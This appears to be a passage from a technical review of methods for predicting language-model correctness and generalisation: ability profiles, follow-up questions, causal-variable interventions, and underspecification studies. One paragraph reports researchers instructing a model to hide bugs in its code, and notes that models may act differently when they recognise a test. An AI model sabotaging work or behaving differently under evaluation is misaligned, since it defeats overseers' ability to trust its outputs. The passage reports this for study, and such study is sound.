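Here *d* is the demand, *k* sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and θ is the model's ability, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If *k* were 1, it would correctly answer 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% of those at level 5. The model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

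Comparing a model's ability profile with a new question's ratings predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires 2, 1 and 0 respectively, so the model should solve it. The hard olympiad problems require around 4, and sometimes 5, so the model should often fail them.

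To forecast single answers more precisely, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, for each of 15 models. Each forest predicts from a question's 19 ratings, after learning from one model's record of right and wrong answers. They compared these forests with two predictors that work from the question's wording. One was a smaller Llama model trained further for this task, and the other was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. None of the three methods uses the tested model's activations or needs to run that model on the new question.

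The table gives each predictor's AUC for ranking questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar questions | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Further-trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
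| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar questions, the ratings are no better at ranking than the further-trained language model, but training them took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model. The ratings do better than the language model on inputs that differ from the training data. Word embeddings do slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because associations between wording and difficulty in one benchmark don't hold in another. The ratings also give more reliable probabilities than the language model. On new benchmarks, their calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) is about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model.

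Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, says the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUC, since Zhou and colleagues report AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar questions. But AUC and accuracy are different measures. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

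Predictions for reasoning models generalised less well to new benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. They expect better coverage to raise predictive performance on new benchmarks to the level seen on familiar questions, but they have not tested this.

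### Asking the model about its answer

Someone who can run the model on the new question has more evidence to predict from. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer and then ask it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For each question they record the probability the model gives to "yes". A linear classifier then uses a weighted sum of these probabilities to predict whether the answer is right, with weights fitted to earlier answers that the researchers had already marked right or wrong. The classifier also uses the model's confidence before and after it answers and, where there is a fixed set of options, the probability of each option.

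The researchers compared this method with a probe trained on the model's activations at the last position in the text. The table shows the range of AUCs for three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights.

| Test | Follow-up questions | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.95–0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| SQuAD (open-ended) | 0.89–0.96 | 0.70–0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.70–0.90 | 0.70–0.87 |
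| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.72–0.96 | 0.84–0.95 |
| WinoGrande (two options) | 0.53–0.54 | 0.54–0.59 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 0.60–0.75 | 0.60–0.67 |
| DHate (spotting hate speech) | 0.79–0.86 | 0.96–1.00 |

The follow-up questions predicted much better than the probe on the open-ended tests. On the other five tests, the probe did better in nine of the fifteen comparisons, and by a wide margin for hate speech, so the results don't show that behaviour is a better predictor than internals in general. The follow-up questions also need about 50 extra runs for every answer, while the probe reads activations at one position. The extra runs don't fully explain the gap on the open-ended tests, because the model's confidence after seeing its own answer, a single number, already beat the probe there, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.92.

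The probe also failed to generalise to new data. When Sam and colleagues trained both methods on SQuAD and tested them on Natural Questions, using the largest Llama model, the follow-up question method had an AUC of 0.90 and the probe 0.49, about the same as guessing. Training on Natural Questions and testing on SQuAD gave 0.79 and 0.50. A classifier trained on one Llama model's follow-up answers also worked on a larger Llama model, with an AUC above 0.8, but a probe cannot be transferred this way because the two models have different numbers of activations.

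Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated pieces of text, and the models' responses were still useful for prediction, though generally less so. The classifier may therefore be relying on statistical patterns that have little to do with whether the models know when they are wrong.

Results were much weaker for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the open-ended tests. For GPT-4o-mini, asking the original question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed worked slightly better. The probe could not be tested on either model because their activations were not accessible. All the models in the study are now old, and the very high figures may be limited to the Llama family.

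Demand ratings and follow-up questions both predict whether an answer will be correct. Either method might be used to anticipate an error, but neither would show what the wrong answer will be.

### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone asks it again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often this happens with questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

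The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variations in a family, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve every family but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

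A model's single-try score is weak evidence of its consistency because it doesn't show how the failures are spread across questions. Suppose a model is right on 97% of single tries. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will answer 97% of questions correctly four times in a row. If it has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try, that figure falls to 0.97⁴, or about 89%. One correct answer guarantees success on the next try at that question in the first case, but leaves the risk of failure at 3% in the second.

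Repeating each question would distinguish the two cases without any knowledge of the model's internals. Sorting the failures by type also helps. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in this benchmark, so a forecaster who knows that a question depends on a picture can predict better than by using the overall average.

### What extrapolation from tests assumes

Any forecast from past behaviour depends on the tested inputs being representative of the new ones. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly tested natural science. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the 699 hardest appeared 500 times each, its score would drop below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not have changed. Ability profiles can therefore correct for a different mix of difficulty, provided that the scales capture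 whatever makes the new questions difficult. The fall in AUC on new benchmarks suggests that the scales capture only part of it. Zhou and colleagues also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, so their figures are weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast a model's success at writing a report.

*Humanity's First Exam* is deliberately unrepresentative of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The top models' error rate of 2% to 4% is therefore probably higher than their error rate on easy questions in general. Even a representative sample may be too small to include a rare failure.

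Predicting a model's behaviour from tests also requires that it behave the same way in later use. A model's outputs depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys it can add without the user seeing them. Sam and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to hide bugs in the code it wrote. Tests of the model without that instruction would have given no warning. The follow-up questions did separate the sabotaged version from the normal one with 100% accuracy, but only after the researchers had trained a classifier on examples of both. A company might also replace the model behind an online service with a cheaper one, and the old test results would then describe a model that is no longer running. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

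Lastly, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls smoothly as demand rises, both between and beyond the tested points. Their benchmarks contain few questions above level 5, where the strongest models still often succeed, so any ability estimate above 5 depends on the assumed shape of the curve. They also assume that success reaches zero at level 20, where no model has been observed, and give that point half of the total weight in the fit, which keeps the curves well behaved.

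A model's accuracy on one task can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a slightly different one. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple additions right, and is then given exercises of ten such additions that count as correct only if all ten answers are right. The additions are no harder, but if the errors are independent, the model will pass only about 60% of the exercises (0.95¹⁰). Zhou and colleagues included the scale for a task's length partly to account for this effect.

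An assumption can also fail for inputs that lie between two tested ones. The switch network outputs 0 when both dials are at 0 and when both are at 1. A tester might reasonably assume that the output stays near 0 in between, and would miss the peak of 1 at the halfway point.

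## Predicting correct and incorrect answers from causal variables

If a model answers a type of question correctly by following a known procedure, it should keep answering correctly as long as it follows that procedure. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use this idea to predict when a model will answer correctly. They use the algorithm-first strategy to find causal variables, which are intermediate values of the algorithm that affect the model's output. They then check whether those variables still work as expected on a new question.

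### Locating a variable

In one task, a language model has to determine whether a price falls within a range, such as whether $5 is between $2 and $8. Earlier research had proposed an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is yes if both are true.

The next step is to find each variable in the activations. Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, assumes that a variable lies along a few directions in the activations at one layer and one position in the text. To test a set of directions, researchers run the model on two questions, a base and a source. They replace the part of the base's activations that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from the source, and let the base run continue:

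*r*_new = *r*_base + *Q*ᵀ*Q*(*r*_source − *r*_base)

Here *r* is a list of activations, and the rows of *Q* are the directions, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are two activations, with values (3, 1) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run, and one direction, (0.6, 0.8). The component along that direction is 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source. The swap therefore moves the base by 2 along the direction, to (4.2, 2.6), and leaves its perpendicular component unchanged.

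The algorithm predicts what each swap should do. In these examples, researchers copy only the variable for "above the lower limit".

| Base question | Source question | Value copied | Predicted effect on the base's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $5 between $2 and $8? | Is $4 between $6 and $9? | False | Yes becomes no |
| Is $4 between $6 and $9? | Is $5 between $2 and $8? | True | No becomes yes |
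| Is $5 between $2 and $8? | Is $7 between $3 and $4? | True | Stays yes |

The last swap tests whether the directions encode the variable and not just the final answer. The correct answer to the source question is no, so if the directions encoded the answer, the swap would change the model's answer to the base question from yes to no.

DAS starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Other alignments might score just as highly as the one DAS finds. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. The best place to find both variables in that model was the whole-number part of the item's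 price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower limit and layers 11 and 12 for the upper limit.

### From a variable to a forecast

Huang and colleagues propose two ways to use a variable once they have located it. In counterfactual simulation, the new question serves as the source, and its variable goes into *k* base questions that the model answered correctly. The score is the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts:

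score = (1/*k*) · Σᵢ 1[answer after swap *i* = answer the algorithm predicts for swap *i*]

The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. With 16 base questions, a variable that has the expected effect in 15 of them scores 0.94, and one that has it in 9 scores 0.56. The higher score suggests that the model is using its usual procedure on the new question, so its answer is more likely to be right. Using several base questions matters because everything else in the activations, which Huang and colleagues call the background *B*, can also affect the output. Averaging over backgrounds estimates how strongly the variable *V* determines the output *Y* by itself:

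P(*Y* | *V*) = E_B[P(*Y* | *V*, *B*)]

Another version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) and doesn't require reading the answers.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found, again using only questions that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the likeliest value:

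score = max_v P(*V* = *v* | activations)

If the classifier is 97% sure that the price is above the lower limit, the score is 0.97. If it is split 55 to 45, the score is 0.55, and the model is more likely to be wrong. The score can be high even when the answer is wrong, because the model may clearly compute the wrong value.

They compared these methods with two baselines. Output confidence is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens it produces:

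confidence = (1/*n*) · Σₜ log P(token *t*)

The average covers either the first *n* tokens or only those that state the answer. The other baseline is a correctness probe like the one Sam and colleagues used. It usually reads the last token of the prompt, whether or not anything there has a causal role in the task. Unlike the two causal methods, it needs wrong answers in its training data.

### Results on familiar and shifted questions

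Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024. Besides the price task, the model had to pick the unrepeated name in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books. For each of the five tasks, they made two kinds of shifted question by changing details that should not affect the answer, and they chose changes that made the model less accurate. For instance, rewording the name task cut accuracy from 98% to 71%.

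On familiar questions, no method was best on every task. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC on names (0.999) and countries (0.924). The ordinary correctness probe beat it on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919). On multiple-choice questions, confidence was slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.798 for value probing and 0.785 for counterfactual simulation.

Counterfactual simulation did much better on shifted questions, where it was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The table gives AUCs for seven of them. The confidence column shows the best version of the confidence score for each change, which slightly favours confidence.

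| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: unrepresentative examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: added option that says the answer is A | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
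| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Longer Harry Potter passages were one of the two exceptions, with confidence scoring clearly higher. The lead on the reworded Harry Potter question is too small to mean much, since the simulation's score had a standard deviation of 0.056 across three random splits of the data. Value probing was less reliable than simulation, scoring 0.870 on price questions with typing errors but only 0.611 on Chinese names.

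Simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the shift. In the country task, Huang and colleagues put example cities from a single country in the prompt and then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the AUC was 0.933 for confidence and 0.932 for simulation. With examples from Panama, accuracy was 78% and the AUCs were 0.792 and 0.934. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.931.

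For the multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm covers only part of the task. MMLU's questions span 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law, and share only their format, so the algorithm has one variable, the position of the chosen option. It doesn't describe how the model decides which option is right, and most mistakes presumably occur in that step.

The comparison with confidence is not entirely fair. Answers in the price task were free text, so the confidence score could average over as many as 98 tokens, most of which had little to do with the verdict. With a different currency sign, counterfactual simulation did well only when the researchers extracted the yes or no from each output; the version that used token probabilities scored 0.624, about the same as confidence. Simulation also takes *k* runs per prediction. With the same number of runs, someone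 could ask the model the question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree, or ask it follow-up questions, as Sam and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues tried neither, so the gap between 0.856 and 0.631 probably overstates what the internal account adds to a good behavioural method.

In the price and name tasks, one can predict whether an answer is correct much more simply, by working out the right answer with the algorithm and comparing it with the model's. These tasks are useful for testing the causal methods, but the methods would be worth using only where the right answer is hard to compute.

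### A test on computer code

Judging whether a program works is closer to such a case, because checking the answer means running tests. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then give a one-word verdict on whether each was correct. The causal variable was the model's internal yes-or-no verdict, which the researchers located with DAS. They then tried to predict whether the verdict was right. The table shows AUCs for predictors tested on the programming language they were trained on and on a different one.

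| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method in a new language by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a statistically reliable lead. Predicting across benchmarks was harder still. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors for Qwen3-Coder on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and value probing 0.485, both slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552.

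Even on Qwen3-Coder, the causal variable helped to identify the problems on which the model was an unreliable judge, but not the particular programs it misjudged. A predictor can raise its AUC over all programs by recognising which problems tend to produce bad verdicts. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the two causal methods and the ordinary probe all scored about 0.62 in a new language.

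Their results do support one part of the original claim, that the choice of directions matters. When tested on Qwen3-Coder in a new language, value probes scored 0.70 to 0.75 on the six directions that DAS had learned, and 0.48 to 0.61 on six randomly chosen directions. For this model, reading the variable worked as well as swapping it and avoided 16 extra runs per program.

### Whether a more accurate location predicts better

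IIA measures how accurately researchers have located a variable, so it can show whether a more accurate internal account gives better predictions. Huang and colleagues varied the layer and the number of directions, and compared each version's IIA with its AUC on familiar questions. Versions with a higher IIA generally predicted better, but once IIA approached 1, further increases did not improve prediction.

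Some versions with a very high IIA predicted poorly on shifted questions, particularly those in early layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not it goes on to give the right answer. In the price task, the model has to register the item's price before it can compare it with the limits. Copying a different price into the run would change the answer, so the price is a cause of the answer. But if the model registered the price correctly in 99% of the questions it got right and 98% of those it got wrong, checking this step would give an AUC of only 0.505, barely better than guessing. If the comparison with the lower limit worked in 99% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones, checking that step would give an AUC of 0.845. A good predictor has to be a step that sometimes fails and whose failure leads to a wrong answer.

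Campos and colleagues found a similar problem in later layers. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, DAS reached an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95, but value probing had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than with random directions. In layers 11 and 13, the IIA was much lower, at 0.54 to 0.64, but the AUC was 0.56 to 0.68. A direction can control the model's verdict without indicating whether the verdict is correct, and a late layer may hold little more than the word the model is about to produce. Campos and colleagues therefore chose layers by how well they predicted answers on held-out problems rather than by IIA. Huang and colleagues also suggest choosing the location that predicts better when two have similar IIA.

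### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Both studies needed a known algorithm to look for. An algorithm for comparing prices is easy to write down, but every mathematical olympiad problem needs its own solution. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition on such problems, named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after certain changes to the problem. Some changes reword the problem, rename its variables, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Others make it impossible to solve, in which case the model should say so. Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or behavioural evidence alone.

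The organisers find the true labels by running each model on the changed problems. In their examples, rewording a geometry problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60%. Making another problem unsolvable cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 100% to 10%.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations at the last input token reached 58.37% accuracy (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69.23% (±10.13 points). The margins are presumably the spread over ten rounds of cross-validation. They overlap, so this is weak evidence that confidence predicts better than the probe.

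The probe's figure may also be too high. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), who entered the competition, point out that it comes from the best-performing layer. Among dozens of useless probes, a few will beat 50% by luck. They report that accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen without using the test data.

Their own entry uses probes to estimate how difficult a problem is. They measured how long one model reasoned about each of 497 olympiad problems, then trained probes to predict that length from each small model's activations as it read the problem. If the predicted length is short, the entry forecasts that the model's answer will survive the changes. On the hidden validation sets, the entry got 10 of 14 cases right in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always making the same forecast for a given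 model got 9 and 12 right, respectively. They could not load the largest model in the main track, so 11 of the 21 forecasts used no information about its internals.

A lead of one or two cases could easily be luck. On 34 labelled examples, the probe was right 28 times, compared with 18 for the constant forecasts and 24 for a forecast based only on the problem's length. But Ishraq and colleagues had used the same examples to decide that easier problems should count as safer. On a different set of mathematics problems, the relation reversed and the AUC fell from 0.883 to 0.346.

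The difficulty probe also has no demonstrated causal role. When Ishraq and colleagues pushed one model's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's later readings changed, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. They tested only one layer and one strength, so a larger intervention might have had an effect.

Ishraq and colleagues think the labels depend mostly on whether a model detects a contradictory premise. In a sample of olympiad problems, adding such a premise was the most damaging change in 43% of cases, though only seven problems were eligible. In a separate test, one of the small models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never flagged the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the original problem's answer. If they are right, a causal variable for a step in the solution would be of limited use here, and researchers would need to find one for whether the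 model checks the premises.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a 25 October 2026 deadline for entries and an 11 December workshop, where the organisers plan to present the final results.

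## Predicting which rule a network will follow on new inputs

Someone who knew the rule a network follows could predict its answers as well as whether they will be correct. But networks that score equally well on familiar inputs may have learned different rules.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On sentences similar to those used in training, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

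The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to reveal whether a model assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses this shortcut will answer that it does. On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% for the worst copy to 66.2% for the best.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out familiar data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed can then decide which rule a model follows, so retrained copies behave differently on shifted inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in systems for computer vision, medical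 imaging, language and health records. When the data reward the wrong rule, by contrast, retrained copies all fail in the same way. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and any model that fitted those pictures as well as possible would have used the ink.

The weights of the BERT copies do reflect the split. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how researchers grouped the copies by whether they could move from one copy's weights to another's without passing through much worse models. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting by accuracy on the shortcut sentences, although grouping by weights alone doesn't show which group uses the shortcut.

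### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast the rule itself from a network's activations on familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position *j*, in a string of length *n*:

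- Counting: true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- Nesting: true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly by following either one. The shifted strings, such as `())(()`, satisfied only the counting rule.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
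| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total ends at 0, so the counting rule gives true. But the total drops to −1 at position 3, where a closing bracket has no matching opening bracket, so the nesting rule gives false.

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and attention heads, the random seeds and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the shifted strings, 66 networks always answered true, which matches the counting rule, and 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, which is close to the nesting rule. Many other networks fell between these two groups.

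On shifted strings, eighteen single-layer networks instead answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

### Reading the rule from attention

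An attention head controls how much information each position in a transformer takes from the other positions by assigning them shares that add up to 1. These networks produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at the shares each head assigned from that marker.

They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at position 3 above. A head tracks violations on a string if one threshold separates its shares for violations from its shares for all other brackets. Shares of 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 would qualify, with the remaining 0.10 going to the markers. The reverse pattern, with a low share at position 3 and higher shares everywhere else, would also qualify. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

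Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads attend to violations in every string. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend to the positions without violations. The two types behave alike on the familiar string `())))(`, which ends on a violation. On `())(()`, a violation-detecting head attends to position 3 and a sign-matching head attends to the other five. Of the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

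No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings followed the nesting rule on more than half of the shifted strings. Of all the networks that followed the rule this often, 68% had the head. The rest may have used another method, since a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out networks. The table gives the AUC for ranking nesting networks above the others. General attention statistics are 15 numbers defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest share of attention any position receives. Training settings are the number of layers and heads and the weight decay.

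| Predictor | Held-out networks, settings seen before | Held-out networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings alone gave the best forecast. The internals were more useful for settings the predictor had not seen, where the settings alone did little better than chance.

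A tester could also run the network on `())(()`. Li and colleagues exclude this evidence because they want to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. But the definition of a hierarchical head uses the nesting rule, and anyone who knows both rules can write a string that separates them and test the network on it. The general statistics avoid this objection, but a classifier has to learn what they indicate from other networks whose answers on shifted strings are already known.

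### Forming questions

The second experiment used 79 six-layer language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. In the familiar sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary" gave the same question. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

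Here the sign that a model would follow the hierarchical rule was an attention head in its first three layers that, just before the question began, gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them mostly followed the hierarchical rule on shifted sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule on shifted sentences, 85% had such a head.

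Those percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the hierarchical rule. Always predicting that rule would have been right for 67% of the models, compared with about 72% when predicting from the head. In a cross-validated test of which models belonged to the hierarchical cluster, predictions from the head had an AUC of 0.76. The gain is modest, but differences in training settings cannot explain it, because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds.

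### Forecasting a rule without implementing it

To test whether the heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This removes the attention patterns and leaves everything else in place. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often on shifted strings, as one would expect if those heads helped apply it. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were also associated with it. Changing one head at a time had the same effects, but they were smaller.

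An account in which sign-matching heads apply the rule would not be faithful, but it would still give good forecasts. A pattern can be used to predict a rule if the same training that produces the rule also tends to produce the pattern. The idle unit h3 in the switch network has no effect on the output, but if such units appeared mainly in networks that had learned one particular rule, finding one would still help predict which rule a network had learned. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on shifted strings.

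The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. It appeared when Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on shifted strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to picking out violations. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast requires, removing the attention patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. In the question-forming models, the heads more clearly predicted behaviour without causing it. Removing the predictive heads changed accuracy on shifted sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not affect accuracy on familiar sentences.

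Intervening only on familiar strings might also have misled researchers into thinking that attention patterns hardly mattered to the bracket networks. Removing the patterns reduced the networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6%, and the effects on familiar and shifted strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues think the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

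### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues defend the instrumentalist view that an account of a network's internals is good enough if it predicts what the network will do. They point out that geneticists learn from correlations too, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers need to state causal claims precisely to know when a finding will hold elsewhere. Being able to read refusal from a model's activations with a probe does not show that the activations influence refusal. Even a successful intervention supports a causal claim only about the conditions tested.

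The question-forming models show that a pattern can be predictive without having a measurable causal role, but a pattern can also have a causal role without being predictive. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then trained each one on a new task, calculating angles between lines that join cities. The training examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. The networks scored nearly the same after the first stage, yet their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%.

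Yang and Park showed by intervention that the activations caused the difference in accuracy. When they pushed the activations of two poor networks towards those of one of the best, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training a poor network to copy the good one's outputs left it at about 7%. But the intervention did not show which property of the activations to measure, and nobody could reliably pick out the good networks in advance. Summaries of the activations' geometry barely correlated with later accuracy, and the best probe placed only 7 of the 15 good networks in the top tenth.

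The evidence for the causal view is stronger on whether a predictor keeps working when the inputs change. Causal variables were the more robust predictors of correct answers in most of the shifts that Huang and colleagues tested. A correlational measure may work for only one kind of shift. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how far image classifiers compress their activations for each class of object. They used this to forecast which of two published versions of a network would adapt better to new classes. Their forecasts were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with the higher test accuracy was right in 37%.

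But that baseline is weak. The measures favoured the first version in 13 of the 14 networks behind those comparisons, and always choosing the first version would have been right 85 times, or 67%. Ordinary test accuracy also predicted better than the measures when the shifted inputs were blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar classes.

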